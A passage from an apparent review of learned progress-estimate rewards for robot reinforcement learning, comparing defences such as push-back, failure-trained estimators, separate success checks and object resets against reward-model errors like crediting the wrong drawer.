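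*ProgAgent* uses a similar estimator to learn several tasks in sequence. Its version of push-back pulls predictions on the learner's images towards a mean of zero and a wide spread, which makes it more like using zero labels. On three simulated tasks, *ProgAgent* succeeded in 98.8, 73.5 and 72.6 per cent of attempts, compared with 43.1, 54.8 and 61.7 per cent for the ranking method of Yang and colleagues. Much of that gap may come from *ProgAgent*'s measures against forgetting earlier tasks. Removing only push-back, which is a more direct test of its effect, substantially reduced success at closing a window.

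*ProgAgent* uses exact potential-based shaping without a task reward, so the shaping theorem does not give the guarantee the paper claims. Only the progress estimate at the end of a time-limited attempt can favour one policy over another, so an error in that estimate directly affects what the learner is trying to achieve. The abstract mentions trials on real robots, but the paper reports none and lists the move to physical robots as future work.

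### Which defence helps with which failure

Researchers have tried most of the proposed defences on policies that were optimising the reward, although rarely on physical robots.

| Defence | Failure it addresses | Evidence under optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty when several networks disagree | Unfamiliar states | Simulation, with a small average gain |
| Push-back | Unfamiliar states | Simulation |
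| Training the estimator on failures | Misleading cues | Simulation |
| Separate success check | Misleading cues, ambiguous goals | Simulation, wrong drawer only |
| Resetting other objects before scoring | Credit for moving the wrong object | Simulation, then trials on a robot |
| Weaker optimisation | Any error, by slowing its spread | Simulation |

Disagreement between networks can reveal errors only if the networks make different mistakes. Networks trained on the same demonstrations may all learn to track elapsed time or give credit for the same wrong drawer. This may be one reason Lee and colleagues' uncertainty penalty added 2 points or less to their progress estimator. Tian and colleagues raise the related objection that, without examples of failure, it is very hard to calibrate how often a model mistakes failure for success.

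Push-back might help when the learner opens the wrong drawer if the estimator had trained only on demonstrations of opening the middle one. The estimator could then lower its estimate for an open upper drawer without contradicting any demonstration. Neither push-back study tested this. Luo and colleagues kept their reward models fixed during training, so their results do not show how an estimator that adapts to the learner would have performed.

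Training on failed attempts can teach an estimator to distinguish real progress from the signs that usually accompany it. Schroeder and colleagues provide the best evidence from learners optimising the estimate. Their learners more often earned high scores for failed attempts when SOLE-R1 had been trained without simulated failures. *Event2Reward* also trains its progress model on failed attempts. It uses time labels from successful demonstrations to set the progress scale, and adds comparisons between moments within successful and failed attempts.

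Tian and colleagues compared ways of describing failures to GVL. Written descriptions barely improved its agreement with people. Adding images of the failures raised accuracy by about 8 per cent on simple tasks, and adding example scores for each moment raised it by about 10 per cent even on pouring and tool use. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, and the group chose the example scores using people's preferences between test attempts, so the gain on a new task could be smaller. For wrong-object errors, Luo and colleagues recommend training examples in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the scene.

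A separate success check helps if it does not share the estimator's error. Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 drawer attempts labelled by the simulator, then multiplied its output by Robometer's score. Training with this combined reward raised the success rate of the policy already trained on learned rewards from 23.0 to 38.5 per cent, while Robometer alone raised it to 31.4 per cent. The share of attempts that opened the upper drawer rose by 2.1 points with the classifier and 6.6 points without it. Labelling the attempts required a definition of success, so this method brings back part of the stated goal that progress rewards were supposed to replace.

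The group's other remedy uses the simulator but needs no success labels. After each attempt, a program moves every object not named in the instruction back to its original position, renders the scene again and gives the new images to Robometer. An arm that opened the upper drawer then appears to have done nothing. With this reward, success in the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's completion measure. On the physical arm, the wrong-object rate was 10.8 per cent instead of 24.2.

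Re-rendering the final scene without resetting anything did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. Withholding the reward whenever another object moved also failed, because successful attempts often nudged the neighbouring drawers. However, the reset would be the wrong remedy for Tian and colleagues' lid example, because putting the bowl back before scoring would erase the evidence of the collision.

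Weaker optimisation limits both the spread of errors and the learner's gains. In the drawer experiments, wrong-object failures increased at every checkpoint as the policy moved away from its starting point. Stopping earlier would have meant fewer of these failures but also fewer additional successes. A rule that stopped training when success levelled off would not have triggered while both rates were rising.

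Liang and colleagues recommend leaving full optimisation until last, because it pushes a learner towards cases where motion or appearance differs from the real state of the task. They would first test an evaluator on selecting actions and rejecting known bad behaviour, then test it in controlled policy updates.
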